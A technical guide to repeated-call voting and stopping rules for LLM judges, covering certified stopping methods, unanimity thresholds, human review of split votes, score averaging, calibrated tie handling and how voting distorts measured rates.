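Adaptive-Consistency does not use the company's pilot data on how the judge's votes usually split. The rule in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) uses the splits on earlier items as the starting point for each new one. After every call, it updates the probability that the current leader is the modal label, and it stops when that probability reaches a target.

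With two labels and a known p, the rule reduces to a fixed lead. For a target of 1 − δ, the lead is

ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)), rounded up

For a 95% target, the required lead is two votes at p = 0.9, three at p = 0.8 and eight at p = 0.6.

With many possible answers, the full calculation becomes too slow because it must consider every way of matching the observed answers to the known probabilities. Huang and colleagues prove that when the probabilities are known, tracking only the two highest counts and the total of the rest requires no extra samples in the limit of very strict targets. Tracking only the highest count can require many more samples if the probabilities are uncertain. Suppose the two most common answers to past items had shares of either 0.51 and 0.10 or 0.49 and 0.48. An answer with about half of the votes could then be a clear winner or one side of a near tie, and only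 the second-highest count distinguishes the two cases.

The researchers simulated a question with eight possible answers, of which the most common had probability 0.5 and the next 0.2. With a 95% target, the rule identified the most common answer in 96.4% of 10,000 runs and took 12.4 calls on average, compared with 12.1 for the full calculation. Adaptive-Consistency with the same target succeeded in 99.5% of runs but took 24.6 calls. With a 70% target, Adaptive-Consistency stopped after one call every time, because a single vote gives it a confidence of 0.75, and it succeeded in only 50.4% of runs.

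A more realistic experiment used 70% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, as past data for the rest. With GPT-4o mini and a 95% target, the rule stopped after one call on every question and still returned the modal answer 96.9% of the time. Adaptive-Consistency made 5.1 calls on average, and accuracy was almost the same, at 85.5% and 86.0% respectively.

This result is efficient, but it would be a problem for a judge. The target applies to the average over all items, so many easy items can hide poor results on the hard ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, 500 of them with p = 0.55, a single call returns the modal label 94.9% of the time. With a target of 94%, the rule would make one call on every reply, including those 500, where a single call is only slightly better than chance. The company would also never see two verdicts on the same reply, so it couldn't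 tell which replies were close.

The method needs past votes from similar items, so Huang and colleagues fall back on Adaptive-Consistency in a new domain. They leave open how well the method works when the past data are misleading.

### Guarantees that allow checking after every call

Some newer rules limit the error rate however often the company checks the votes. They work like a series of bets in which a bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction λ of the current total on yes before each call. A yes verdict multiplies the total by 1 + λ, and a no verdict multiplies it by 1 − λ. If yes is no more likely than no, the bets break even on average at best, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. The company can therefore check after every call and declare yes the modal label as soon as the total reaches 20, with at most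 a 5% chance of being wrong.

With λ = 0.6, seven straight yes votes are enough to stop, since 1.6⁷ is 26.8. On the headache reply, the betting rule takes between 16 and 18 calls on average. Waiting for a lead of three takes 4.8 calls and has an error rate of 1.5%, but calculating that error rate requires knowing that p is 0.8. The betting rule limits the error rate for any p, but it takes more than three times as many calls.

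*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) applies this idea when the company does not know in advance which label will lead. Before each call, its Martingale Majority Certificate bets on the label that is currently ahead. One series of bets is against the runner-up, and another is against all the remaining labels combined. The run stops when both series have won enough. The probability that the returned label is not the modal one is then at most the level chosen at the start.

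*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) covers the case in which new labels may keep appearing, as they can with free-form answers. It tests one label chosen before sampling begins. To be certified, that label must beat the observed runner-up and also be more probable than any label that has not appeared yet. The second condition matters most in short runs. After 20 calls, at a 5% error level, CITE cannot rule out an unseen label with a probability of up to 24%. A yes-or-no judge has a closed list of labels, so it does not need the second condition.

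CITE's guarantee requires choosing the label in advance. A company could make one call, adopt its verdict as the label to test, and count only the calls after that. If that label is not the modal one, the run may never end, so it needs a cap on the number of calls. Ota and colleagues have high-stakes uses in mind, such as sorting emergency-room patients by urgency, where an organisation may need to state its procedure's error rate in advance.

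### What the guarantees leave out

These guarantees apply to the modal label, which may be wrong. If the right label for the headache reply is no, waiting for a lead of two wrongly returns yes with probability 0.941, and waiting for a lead of three raises this to 0.985. The betting rules would also certify yes.

Accepting less certainty about the modal label can produce more correct answers. In a few of Huang and colleagues' tests, their rule found the modal answer less often than Adaptive-Consistency did but was correct slightly more often. On CommonsenseQA, the modal answer was correct 87.6% of the time, while one of the two most common answers was correct 93.3% of the time. Stopping early sometimes returned the second most common answer when it was the right one. A company cannot rely on this, because stopping early just as easily replaces a correct modal label with a wrong one.

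The statistical guarantees also assume that calls are independent and that p stays fixed during the run, so they fail if a cache returns stored responses.

### Allowing the rule to refuse

Even a large budget may not settle a close item. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, simulated ten labels whose top two probabilities differed by 0.05 or less. The most common label over 200 calls was still the wrong one in 21% to 33% of runs. Their rule, BARS, can therefore refuse to answer:

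1. After each call, estimate the gap between the shares of the two leading labels and subtract a margin of error.
2. If the result exceeds a set threshold, continue until the same label comes up several times in a row, then return the most common label over the whole run.
3. If the gap is still unclear after a set number of calls, calculate whether the remaining budget could settle it. If so, use the whole budget and return the most common label. If not, refuse.

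BARS has a certified mode with proven limits on wrong answers, but it needs too many calls for most judging. With settings for up to ten labels and a gap of 0.6, as on the headache reply, it needs roughly 380 to 570 calls before step 2 can begin. The practical mode uses a smaller margin of error and has no proven guarantee.

To compare stopping rules, Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to generate 16 answers to each of 80 GSM8K questions and 80 MATH questions. They tested every rule on the same stored answers and ran BARS in its practical mode.

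| Rule | GSM8K: answered | Correct when answered | Average calls | MATH: answered | Correct when answered | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 100% | 81.2% | 1.0 | 100% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Fixed vote of 8 | 100% | 88.8% | 8.0 | 100% | 70.0% | 8.0 |
| Fixed vote of 16 | 100% | 88.8% | 16.0 | 100% | 73.8% | 16.0 |
| Unanimous window of 2 | 100% | 88.8% | 2.8 | 100% | 70.0% | 3.7 |
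| Unanimous window of 3 | 100% | 88.8% | 4.3 | 100% | 73.8% | 6.0 |
| Martingale Majority Certificate | 100% | 88.8% | 15.8 | 100% | 73.8% | 15.8 |
| BARS without refusal | 100% | 88.8% | 7.7 | 100% | 73.8% | 11.8 |
| BARS | 81.2% | 93.8% | 6.2 | 50.0% | 82.5% | 7.8 |

A unanimous window of three matched the accuracy of the full vote with the fewest calls. The Martingale Majority Certificate used nearly all the calls allowed, so stopping with its guarantee saved almost no calls at this scale. BARS used 22% fewer calls than a fixed vote of eight on GSM8K, but it used more calls than the window of three on both tests, so the main reason to choose it is its ability to refuse to answer.

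The questions BARS refused were harder. On GSM8K, the full vote was right on 10 of the 15 refused questions (67%), compared with 94% of the questions BARS answered. On MATH, it was right on 26 of the 40 refused questions (65%), compared with 82.5% of the answered ones, so most refusals on both tests withheld a correct answer. If refusals counted as errors, BARS would score 76.2% on GSM8K and 41.2% on MATH, below every other rule in the table. With only 80 questions per test, the confidence intervals for BARS and the full votes also overlap.

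Refusal is useful only if the refused items then get better treatment, such as review by a person. The company can get a similar effect more cheaply by sampling until one label leads by two votes, and marking the reply as undecided if no label has that lead after ten samples. The results from BARS suggest that undecided replies deserve attention, but those results come from mathematics problems and one small model.

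### Who gains from a stopping rule

A company that makes its own calls to a model keeps any savings from stopping early. A provider that runs the sampling and charges for each reasoning path earns more by sampling more paths. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that publishing the stopping rule and every answer does not prevent overcharging.

Suppose the provider promises to stop sampling once one label leads by two, and the first two answers are yes and yes. An honest provider stops there, but a dishonest one generates another answer. If it is no, the provider inserts it before the last yes and reports yes, no, yes. The model produced all three answers and only their order is false, but neither label ever leads by two, so the provider can keep sampling and charge for each new answer.

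The researchers tested this scheme on Adaptive-Consistency with a 0.95 threshold. The simulated provider stopped adding answers before it would be caught by an audit designed to flag at most 10% of honest runs. With Llama 3.2 3B on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the provider added a median of five answers per run and a mean of 101. On GSM8K, the median was zero and the mean was 13.5. A few runs with closely divided answers accounted for most of the overcharging, because each vote for the runner-up gives the provider a reason to continue.

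The scheme also works against first-to-k, but the damage is limited when there are only two labels, because a provider that promises first-to-3 can never report more than five valid verdicts. A lead rule without a cap has no such limit. The company can avoid the problem by having its own program count the votes and decide when to make each call. If the provider must run the vote, an audit across many items is harder to evade than a check on one.

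### Choosing a rule

For a yes-or-no judge on a modest budget, first-to-3 is the simplest choice if every run must reach a verdict within a fixed number of calls. Stopping when one answer leads by two votes, with a cap of ten calls, uses fewer calls on average but leaves a few runs undecided, so it suits a company that can handle those. The other rules suit more specific needs.

| Rule | Number of labels | Limit on calls | Latency | Guarantee |
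|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-to-k | Best with two | 2k − 1 with two labels | Low: k calls at once, then small batches | With two labels, same result as a majority of 2k − 1 calls |
| First-to-ahead-by-k | Best with two | None without a cap | Low on clear items, high on close ones | Known accuracy only if p is known |
| Adaptive-Consistency | Any | None without a cap | At least four calls at a 0.95 threshold, then usually one at a time | None on the error rate |
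| Unanimous window | Any | The chosen budget | Low: each window runs in parallel | None; usually matches the full vote |
| Plurality certificate | Any | The chosen budget | Moderate: over half of the budget at once, then small batches | Same result as the full vote |
| Bayesian stopping | Any, with past votes on similar items | None without a cap | Usually one call at a time | Average accuracy, if the past data are representative |
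| Martingale Majority Certificate | Any | None without a cap | High: often more than 15 calls | Limits the chance of returning a label that is not modal |
| CITE | Any, including an unknown set | None without a cap | High | Limits the chance of wrongly certifying a label chosen in advance |
| BARS, practical mode | Any | The chosen budget | Moderate | None proven; can refuse close items |

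## Choosing between a label, a score and a rate

The company has to decide what to compute from the votes. For the headache reply, with eight yes votes and two no votes, it could record the label "yes", record a score of 0.8, or count the reply towards the rate at which the chatbot gives medical advice. A label suits a decision about one reply, such as whether someone should look at it. A score suits ranking or comparing replies. A rate describes the chatbot as a whole, and voting can make the rate less accurate.

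### How many yes votes should flag a reply

A missed case and a false alarm are rarely equally serious, so a majority is not always the right threshold. With three calls, the company could also flag a reply if any call returns yes, or only if all three do. If each call returns yes with probability p, the chance of a flag is 1 − (1 − p)³ when one yes is enough, 3p² − 2p³ for a majority and p³ when all three must be yes.

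Suppose 300 of 10,000 replies contain medical advice. The judge returns yes on 80% of calls for those 300 and on 10% of calls for the other 9,700. The program stops each run as soon as its outcome is certain.

| Rule | Missed, out of 300 | False alarms, out of 9,700 | Share of flags that are right | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 60 | 970 | 20% | 10,000 |
| Any yes in three calls | 2 | 2,629 | 10% | 26,700 |
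| Majority of three | 31 | 272 | 50% | 21,800 |
| All three yes | 146 | 10 | 94% | 11,500 |

Unanimity has the highest precision (the share of flags that are right) and needs few calls, because the first no ends the run, but it misses almost half of the medical advice. In this example, its errors do the least total harm if a miss is less than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. Flagging on any yes vote is best if a miss is more than about 82 times as harmful, and a majority is best in between.

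These figures assume that all harmless replies have the same p. If the judge instead flagged the same 970 harmless replies on every call and never flagged the rest, every rule would produce 970 false alarms. The company should therefore compare the rules on its pilot's stored votes and reference labels before choosing one.

### Unanimous votes at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, uses a unanimity rule. Its LLM judges check the tools' output for problems such as false claims or excessive praise, and analysts review what the judges flag (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026, *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*). Before the company adopted the rule, most flags were wrong. When a second model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of checks, it failed to confirm 94% of them.

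The team changed three things across 21 judges. Most judges now make three to five calls, and a response fails only if every call returns "fail". The team also chose a model for each judge separately and softened many of the criteria. For example, the old criterion for excessive praise failed a response with three praising phrases close together. The new one fails a response only if it has at least five and the praise visibly displaces the teaching.

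On 2,482 synthetic test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88. The team judged 24 of the old flags and 43 of the new ones correct, so false flags fell by 99%, from 3,978 to 45, and precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

Voting cannot explain all of this improvement. Requiring more fail votes from the same judge under the same criterion can only reduce the expected number of flags, both correct and incorrect, so the rise in correct flags from 24 to 43 must have another source, such as the new models and criteria. Part of the rise could also come from how the flags were checked, since the team used fixed rules for many of the old flags but checked all the new ones by hand. Five of the 21 judges still make only one call, and one of these, which checks reading level, went from flagging 11.28% of the cases to flagging none.

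The best evidence on voting alone comes from an early test that changed only the number of calls and kept the criteria fixed. For three judges of critical failures, going from one call to a unanimous three cut flags by about 40% on average. If the flags had been independent random errors, each with a 10% chance of occurring on any call, this change would have removed 99% of them. The smaller drop suggests that the judges flagged many of the same cases on every call. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new criteria produced most of the improvement, although they did not test every combination of changes. They tuned the judges on the same cases used to report the results, so the gains on new material may be smaller.

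To check that the judges still caught serious problems, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failures, and the new judges caught all of them. But an obvious failure has a p close to 1, so a unanimous vote catches it easily. A less obvious failure with p = 0.8 would escape a unanimous vote of five 67% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this risk because a separate system monitors student chats in real time, and they advise against using the unanimity rule for front-line moderation.

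MagicSchool also records split votes for lower-priority review, but each run ends at the first pass. If a response passes on the first call, the record can't show whether later calls would have failed it. At p = 0.8, this happens 20% of the time. To find every split vote, a company has to make all the calls.

### Sending split votes to a person

In the example of 10,000 replies, 94% of those with three yes votes contain medical advice, compared with 31% of the 377 replies with two yes votes and one no. If a person reads those 377 and labels them all correctly, the company still misses 31 cases, as with a majority vote, but has 10 false alarms instead of 272. The 2,386 replies with a single yes vote contain only 29 cases, so a person reading them would find about one case in every 82.

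Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tested this kind of review on university programming assignments. Three small models graded 46 students' answers to 130 questions, scoring each answer 20 times from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The procedure, SURE, took the most common score and treated its share of the 20 votes as a measure of certainty. If that share fell below a threshold, a person graded the answer instead. The researchers simulated this step by using a score that one of four human graders had already given.

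The first assignment shows how much of the improvement came from voting and how much from review. The table gives the share of students whose overall grade fell within the range set by the human graders.

| Model | One call | Majority of 20 | Majority with human review | Grading time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7% | 9% | 61% | 49–54% |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 48% | 61% | 87–88% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54% | 52% | 74% | 86–90% |
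| All three combined | – | 46% | 74% | 83–88% |

Voting helped GPT-5 nano considerably but made little difference to the other two models, while review helped all of them. These results are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same assignment they tested on. For the other four assignments, they fixed the threshold at 0.7. With review, the combined models then scored answers correctly about 93% of the time, within the human graders' range of 91% to 95%. The individual models reached only 78% to 89%, because many of their wrong scores had more than 70% of the votes, so nobody reviewed them.

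The simulation probably makes review look better than it would be in practice. The correct score for each answer was the one that the human graders gave most often, and the simulated reviewer was one of the same graders. A new reviewer would probably agree with that score less often.

Korthals and colleagues chose thresholds that maximised the F1 score, which gives equal weight to an undetected error and an unnecessary review. A company more concerned about undetected errors should set a higher threshold and review more replies. In the earlier pilot of 200 replies with ten verdicts each, a threshold of 0.7 would send the 16 replies that split six to four or five to five to a person. A threshold of 0.9 would send 34, including any that split eight to two, like the headache reply. At those rates, 10,000 replies would need 800 reviews with the lower threshold and 1,700 with the higher one. The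 reviewer should also be able to report that the criterion is unclear, because a split vote may reflect two reasonable readings of it.

#### When the votes do not settle

A program can also keep sampling and ask a person only if the votes remain too close, much like the stopping rules that can refuse to answer. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) describes such a system, which labels texts as safe or unsafe. It uses up to three LLM judges in sequence, each with a different role. The system calls a judge repeatedly until one label is clearly ahead. If the judge's budget runs out first, or if the leading label is "escalate", the text goes to the next judge. A clinician sees any text that all three judges escalate.

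On 161 texts about suicide and self-harm, a single call labelled seven of 44 safe texts unsafe (15.9%) and this system labelled four of 42 unsafe (9.5%), excluding texts that went to a clinician. The confidence intervals overlap widely. The same chain with one call per judge had a rate of 11.4%, so much of the small difference may come from using several judges instead of from repeated sampling. The full system made 80 to 90 calls per text.

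Both the single call and the full system labelled 28.3% of the unsafe texts as safe. All versions missed the same texts, so a clinician could not have found them by looking for disagreement between calls. Karnam and Joshi found that some of these texts were appropriate chatbot refusals wrongly marked as unsafe in the dataset, so the true share of misses is probably lower.

The call limit also has to be high enough to reach the required level of confidence. With a limit of 10 or 50 calls per judge, no vote could meet the system's strict rule, so every text went to a clinician. Karnam and Joshi suggest recording whether a judge ran out of calls or chose "escalate". Running out of calls may only mean that the required confidence was too high, while a clear vote for "escalate" means that the judge consistently classed the case as one for a specialist.

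### Why the average score beats the most common one

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no. Suppose a judge scores two summaries from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

| | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Summary B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.7 |

The most common score, or mode, is 4 for both summaries, so comparing modes gives a tie, but the mean shows that the judge tends to prefer A. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared the mean with the verdict at temperature zero, and ties like this explain most of the mean's advantage.

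The researchers read the model's probability for each possible score directly from its output instead of sampling repeatedly. In one experiment, GPT-4o scored pairs of responses from 1 to 9, one response at a time and without written reasoning. Both responses had the same most likely score (the mode) in 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the mean score picked the better response 72% of the time. A tie counted as half a point, so using the mean to break these ties should add about 3.7 percentage points to accuracy. The mean was actually 4.0 points more accurate, at 88.0% compared with 84.0% for the mode. For Llama 3.1 8B, the modes tied on 35% of pairs and the mean was 7.1 points more accurate. On pairs without a tie, the two methods were about equally accurate.

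A finer scale does not reduce ties between modes. When GPT-4o scored from 1 to 99, the modes tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than before. Rounding the mean to a whole number reduced ties to 3%, so a company that wants whole-number scores is better off averaging first and then rounding.

Written reasoning narrowed the distribution of scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's standard deviation was 0.103 when it scored a response directly and 0.039 when it explained itself first. When the distribution is that narrow, the mean carries little more information than the mode. Leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases when judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o only from 87.4% to 88.0%.

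Reasoning may still be useful to a judge. The experiment measured the score probabilities after a single reasoning path at temperature zero, which leaves out the arguments that the model might have made instead. Averaging the scores from several sampled paths would include those arguments, but the experiment did not test this. Reasoning also helped some small models choose directly between two responses. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B on one benchmark fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

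If a provider does not supply token probabilities, the company can average the scores from repeated calls. It should also store the individual scores, because a response with five scores of 1 and five of 5 has the same mean as one with ten scores of 3. For a yes-or-no judge, the mean is the share of yes votes. A majority vote shows whether that share is above one half without showing by how much it is above or below.

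### Counting votes when ties are allowed

Some judges compare two responses and can declare a tie. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, show why this option is useful. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of translations that people had rated as equally good, showing each pair in both orders. When the model had to choose, it picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. When it could declare a tie, it did so 253 times, and picked the first translation 220 times and the second 199 times.

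However, the number of ties depends heavily on the prompt. With three similar prompts, the same model returned a tie in 12%, 21% and 38% of its votes. A majority vote counts these ties the same way under all three prompts, so its results change with the wording.

Dadkhahi and colleagues use labelled examples to learn what a given judge's tie votes mean. For votes on responses A and B, their method first calculates two quantities:

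s = ½ ln((votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1))

t = ln((tie votes + 1) / (all votes + 1))

The first measures which response is ahead and by how much, and the second measures how common ties are. A version of the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, a statistical model of contests that can end in a draw, turns them into probabilities:

P(A is better) = e^(βs) / Z

P(B is better) = e^(−βs) / Z

P(tie) = e^(η + γt) / Z

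Z is the sum of the three numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program chooses β, η and γ to fit a small set of pairs that people have labelled. It then picks the result with the smallest expected error, counting a reversed preference as twice as bad as confusing a preference with a tie. It therefore reports a winner only if that response's probability is above one half, and otherwise reports a tie.

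Suppose the fitted values are β = 1, η = 1 and γ = 0.5, and the judge makes 12 calls on each of two pairs:

| Votes for A, B and tie | P(A is better) | P(B is better) | P(tie) | Most common vote | Calibrated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 | A | Tie |
| 9, 0, 3 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.30 | A | A |

This calibrated method was more accurate than plain voting on all eight tasks the researchers tested. On a factuality test with 12 votes per pair, Gemini was right 56.6% of the time with the calibrated method and 42.4% with plain voting. People labelled 53% of those pairs as ties, but plain voting returned a tie for only about 6%. On translations from Chinese, by contrast, plain voting returned a tie for about 49% of the pairs when the true share was 18%. More votes could not correct either mismatch. On the factuality test, going from four votes to 12 raised the accuracy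 of the calibrated method by three points but lowered that of plain voting by 2.6.

Part of this advantage comes from the labelled examples, which plain voting does not use. But twenty examples were enough to beat plain voting on the two tasks that the researchers describe in most detail, and the gains levelled off after 60 to 80. The examples should come from the company's own task, since settings fitted to translations usually worked poorly on chatbot responses, and vice versa. The method also assumes that a tie lies midway between the other two results. This is true of "equally good", but an "unclear" vote on medical advice may mean that the reply lacks information.

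### Why voting can distort a rate

Voting changes the rate at which a judge returns yes. If a single call returns yes with probability p = 0.3 for every reply, a majority of three returns yes for 21.6% of replies on average, and a majority of nine for 9.9%. With enough votes the rate approaches zero, because the more likely label for every reply is no. If p is above one half, voting pushes the rate towards 100%.

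The company should average single calls if it wants to know how often one call to the judge returns yes, and vote if it wants the share of replies whose modal label is yes. Either figure can differ from the share of replies that actually contain medical advice. In the earlier example, the true share is 3%, but the measured rate is 12.1% with single calls, 5.4% with a majority of three and 1.6% with unanimity.

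The company can correct for this if it knows how often its procedure flags each kind of reply. Let h be the chance that it flags a reply with medical advice and f the chance that it flags a harmless one. The estimated true share is

(reported rate − f) / (h − f)

For single calls, this gives (0.121 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.03, the true share. For a majority of three, h is 0.896 and f is 0.028, and the result is again 0.03.

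The company has to estimate h and f from labelled replies, and small errors in f can greatly change the corrected rate when medical advice is rare. With one call on each of the pilot's 194 harmless replies, the uncertainty in f alone would give the corrected rate a standard error of about three percentage points, as large as the rate itself. With a majority of three, that standard error would be about 1.3 points, because f is smaller. Voting can therefore make the corrected rate more precise, even though it distorts the uncorrected rate.

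#### Vote shares from runs that stopped early

A rule that stops early also distorts the share of yes votes. Take first-to-2 voting on a reply with p = 0.8:

| Final votes (yes to no) | Probability | Share of yes votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0 | 0.640 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.256 | 0.667 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.064 | 0.333 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.040 | 0 |

Every run ends on a vote for the winner, which raises the average share from the true value of 0.8 to 0.832. Averaging over thousands of replies does not remove this bias.

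The company can remove the bias by leaving out the last vote of each run. A run that ends two to nothing then has a share of 1, and one that ends two to one or one to two has a share of one half. The average is 0.640 + 0.5 × 0.320 = 0.8. This works for first-to-k voting with any k above 1 and any number of labels, if the calls are independent. Using only the first verdict of each run is also unbiased, but it discards more data.

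Dividing the total number of yes votes by the total number of calls gives too much weight to replies with close votes, because they take more calls. If half of the replies always get yes and half have p = 0.5, the average p is 0.75, but first-to-2 voting would give a pooled share of 0.72. The company should calculate a corrected share for each reply and then average the shares.

### More replies or more calls on each

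To estimate a rate with a limited number of calls, the company can judge many replies once or fewer replies several times. If it draws n replies at random from a large collection and makes m independent calls on each, the variance of the average yes share is

(V_replies + V_calls / m) / n

V_replies is the variance of p from one reply to another. V_calls is the variance between calls on the same reply, which is the average of p(1 − p), or half the rate at which two such calls disagree. More calls per reply reduce only the V_calls term, while more replies reduce both terms. For a fixed total of nm calls, one call per reply therefore gives the smallest variance, but more calls per reply may be worthwhile if replies are expensive to obtain.

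In the pilot, two calls disagreed on 9.6% of replies, so V_calls is 0.048. If the average p is 0.3, then V_replies is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.048 = 0.162. The company could spend 2,000 calls in these ways:

| Replies | Calls on each | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.4 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2.9 points |

The pilot used the last of these designs because it had to show how the votes split on each reply, and because people had to label every reply. If only a rate is needed, repeated calls are worthwhile only when a new reply costs much more than a call. With these variances, a second call per reply is worthwhile if finding and preparing a reply costs more than 6.75 times as much as a call. If it costs 20 times as much, two or three calls per reply are best.

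Repeats also help once there are no more items to add. Feng and colleagues derive the variance for a benchmark with a fixed number of items. The part due to differences between items shrinks as the sample covers more of the benchmark and disappears when it covers all of it, leaving only the variation between calls. If the company judges all 10,000 of its replies once, that variation gives the rate a standard error of only 0.2 points, so even then it has little reason to repeat the calls.

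If the company can afford repeated calls, it can use them to vary the prompt's wording, which also affects the verdicts. *Position* (2025) recommends at least three wordings of each question and advises against repeating calls with the same wording, because random variation between calls averages out over many questions.

When the company repeats calls, it should estimate their variation from the individual replies, which is much more reliable than running the whole evaluation several times and comparing the final rates. In a simulation in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), estimates from the final results had about 500 times the variance of estimates that used the same data question by question.

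The same approach helps with comparisons. To test whether a new chatbot gives more medical advice than the old one, the company should send both the same questions, compare the results question by question and average the differences, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. This removes much of the variation they share because some questions invite medical advice from any chatbot. The paper also advises against changing the sampling temperature just to reduce variance.

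### Giving uncertain items more calls

If the company needs an accurate score for every item, giving each item the same number of calls is wasteful, because some items' scores vary far more than others'. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, propose a method that aims to minimise the largest error on any item. It first makes some calls on every item to estimate how much that item's scores vary. Each further call goes to the item with the largest ratio of estimated variance to calls so far. If one item has a variance of 4 and another has a variance of 1, the first ends up with 80 of 100 calls and the second with 20.

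The researchers tested the adaptive method on 1,000 responses, drawing from 30 stored scores for each response and quality. They report that it needs about half as many calls as an equal split to reach the same worst error, but their detailed results are more mixed. Across two models and four qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, 50,000 adaptive calls matched or beat 100,000 equally divided calls in four of eight cases. The adaptive method beat an equal split of the same size in all eight. Even 50,000 calls allowed 50 per response, and the method used about 20 on each before it began to adapt. A company that plans three to five calls per reply would have none left to redistribute.

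This allocation also does not suit a rate or an overall average. For the two items above, the 80-to-20 split estimates their average score no more precisely than an even split. The best split for the average divides the calls in proportion to each item's standard deviation, about 67 to 33, which lowers the variance of the estimate by 10%.

The UK AI Security Institute has released optstop, a free software tool that decides when an evaluation has enough data. It calculates a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true value, and stops sampling when the interval is narrower than a chosen width (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). It does this separately for each item and for each group of items, such as one model's results on one task, so sampling can stop for one item after a few matching results and continue for others in the group.

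Pilditch tested it in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten planned runs per item. With a target width of five percentage points, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs. The average score changed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. For right-or-wrong results, the savings were 59% to 84%.

Ten runs per item is a generous baseline, because a company that wants only a rate could judge each item once and make 90% fewer calls without any special software. With the variances from the pilot, judging each of 200 replies once gives a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 2.9 points for judging each one ten times. The tool is more useful when the company does not know in advance how much its items vary, or when it needs estimates for several groups.

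The tool may stop before it reaches every item, so the items must be in random order. Three of the nine tests stopped after 54 to 142 of 2,000 runs. If the easy items had come first, the result would have been too high.

Rare events need extra care, because a long series of no verdicts looks precise even if the next reply would get a yes. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so it continues for longer. The company can make a similar check by hand. If a random sample of 300 replies contains no yes verdicts, the 95% upper limit on the judge's rate of yes verdicts is still about 1%.

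A narrow interval may also miss the true value. In one of Pilditch's simulations of right-or-wrong results, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. If a decision depends on whether the rate is above or below a fixed limit, the company should collect more data than the stopping rule requires or check the result on a new random sample.

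## When the majority of samples is wrong

Voting makes each item's final label more likely to be the one the judge gives that item most often, whether or not that label is right. A yes-or-no judge therefore becomes more accurate on replies it usually labels correctly and less accurate on replies it usually labels wrongly. Stopping early with first-to-k does not change this.

When a company has both kinds of reply, the total accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose a single call is right with probability 0.9 on each of 8,000 replies and with probability 0.4 on each of another 2,000:

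| Calls per reply | Right out of the 8,000 | Right out of the 2,000 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,200 | 800 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 7,776 | 704 | 84.8% |
| 5 | 7,932 | 635 | 85.7% |
| 9 | 7,993 | 533 | 85.3% |
| 25 | 8,000 | 308 | 83.1% |
| Unlimited | 8,000 | 0 | 80.0% |

The early votes correct most of the random errors on the 8,000 replies. By the ninth call hardly any of those errors remain, so further votes mainly add errors on the other 2,000.

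### A judge that got worse with more votes

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* contains an example of this pattern. The researchers collected 2,458 pairs, each with a model's output and one written requirement, and had people label whether the output met it. Of these pairs, 843 came from coding agents, whose records averaged about 49,000 tokens. A judge had to search the whole record for evidence, for example to check whether the agent had read a file before editing it.

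Six judges each made nine calls per item on a fixed fifth of the data, at temperature 1. The table shows how much voting changed their scores on the coding requirements, in percentage points compared with a single call.

| Judge | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
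| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.5 | +4.0 |

Five judges improved with more votes, and most of their gains came from the first three to five. GPT-OSS-120B improved slightly with three votes and then declined. Extra votes brought it close to 100% accuracy on the 80.2% of requirements that it usually judged correctly, but on the other 19.8% its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine.

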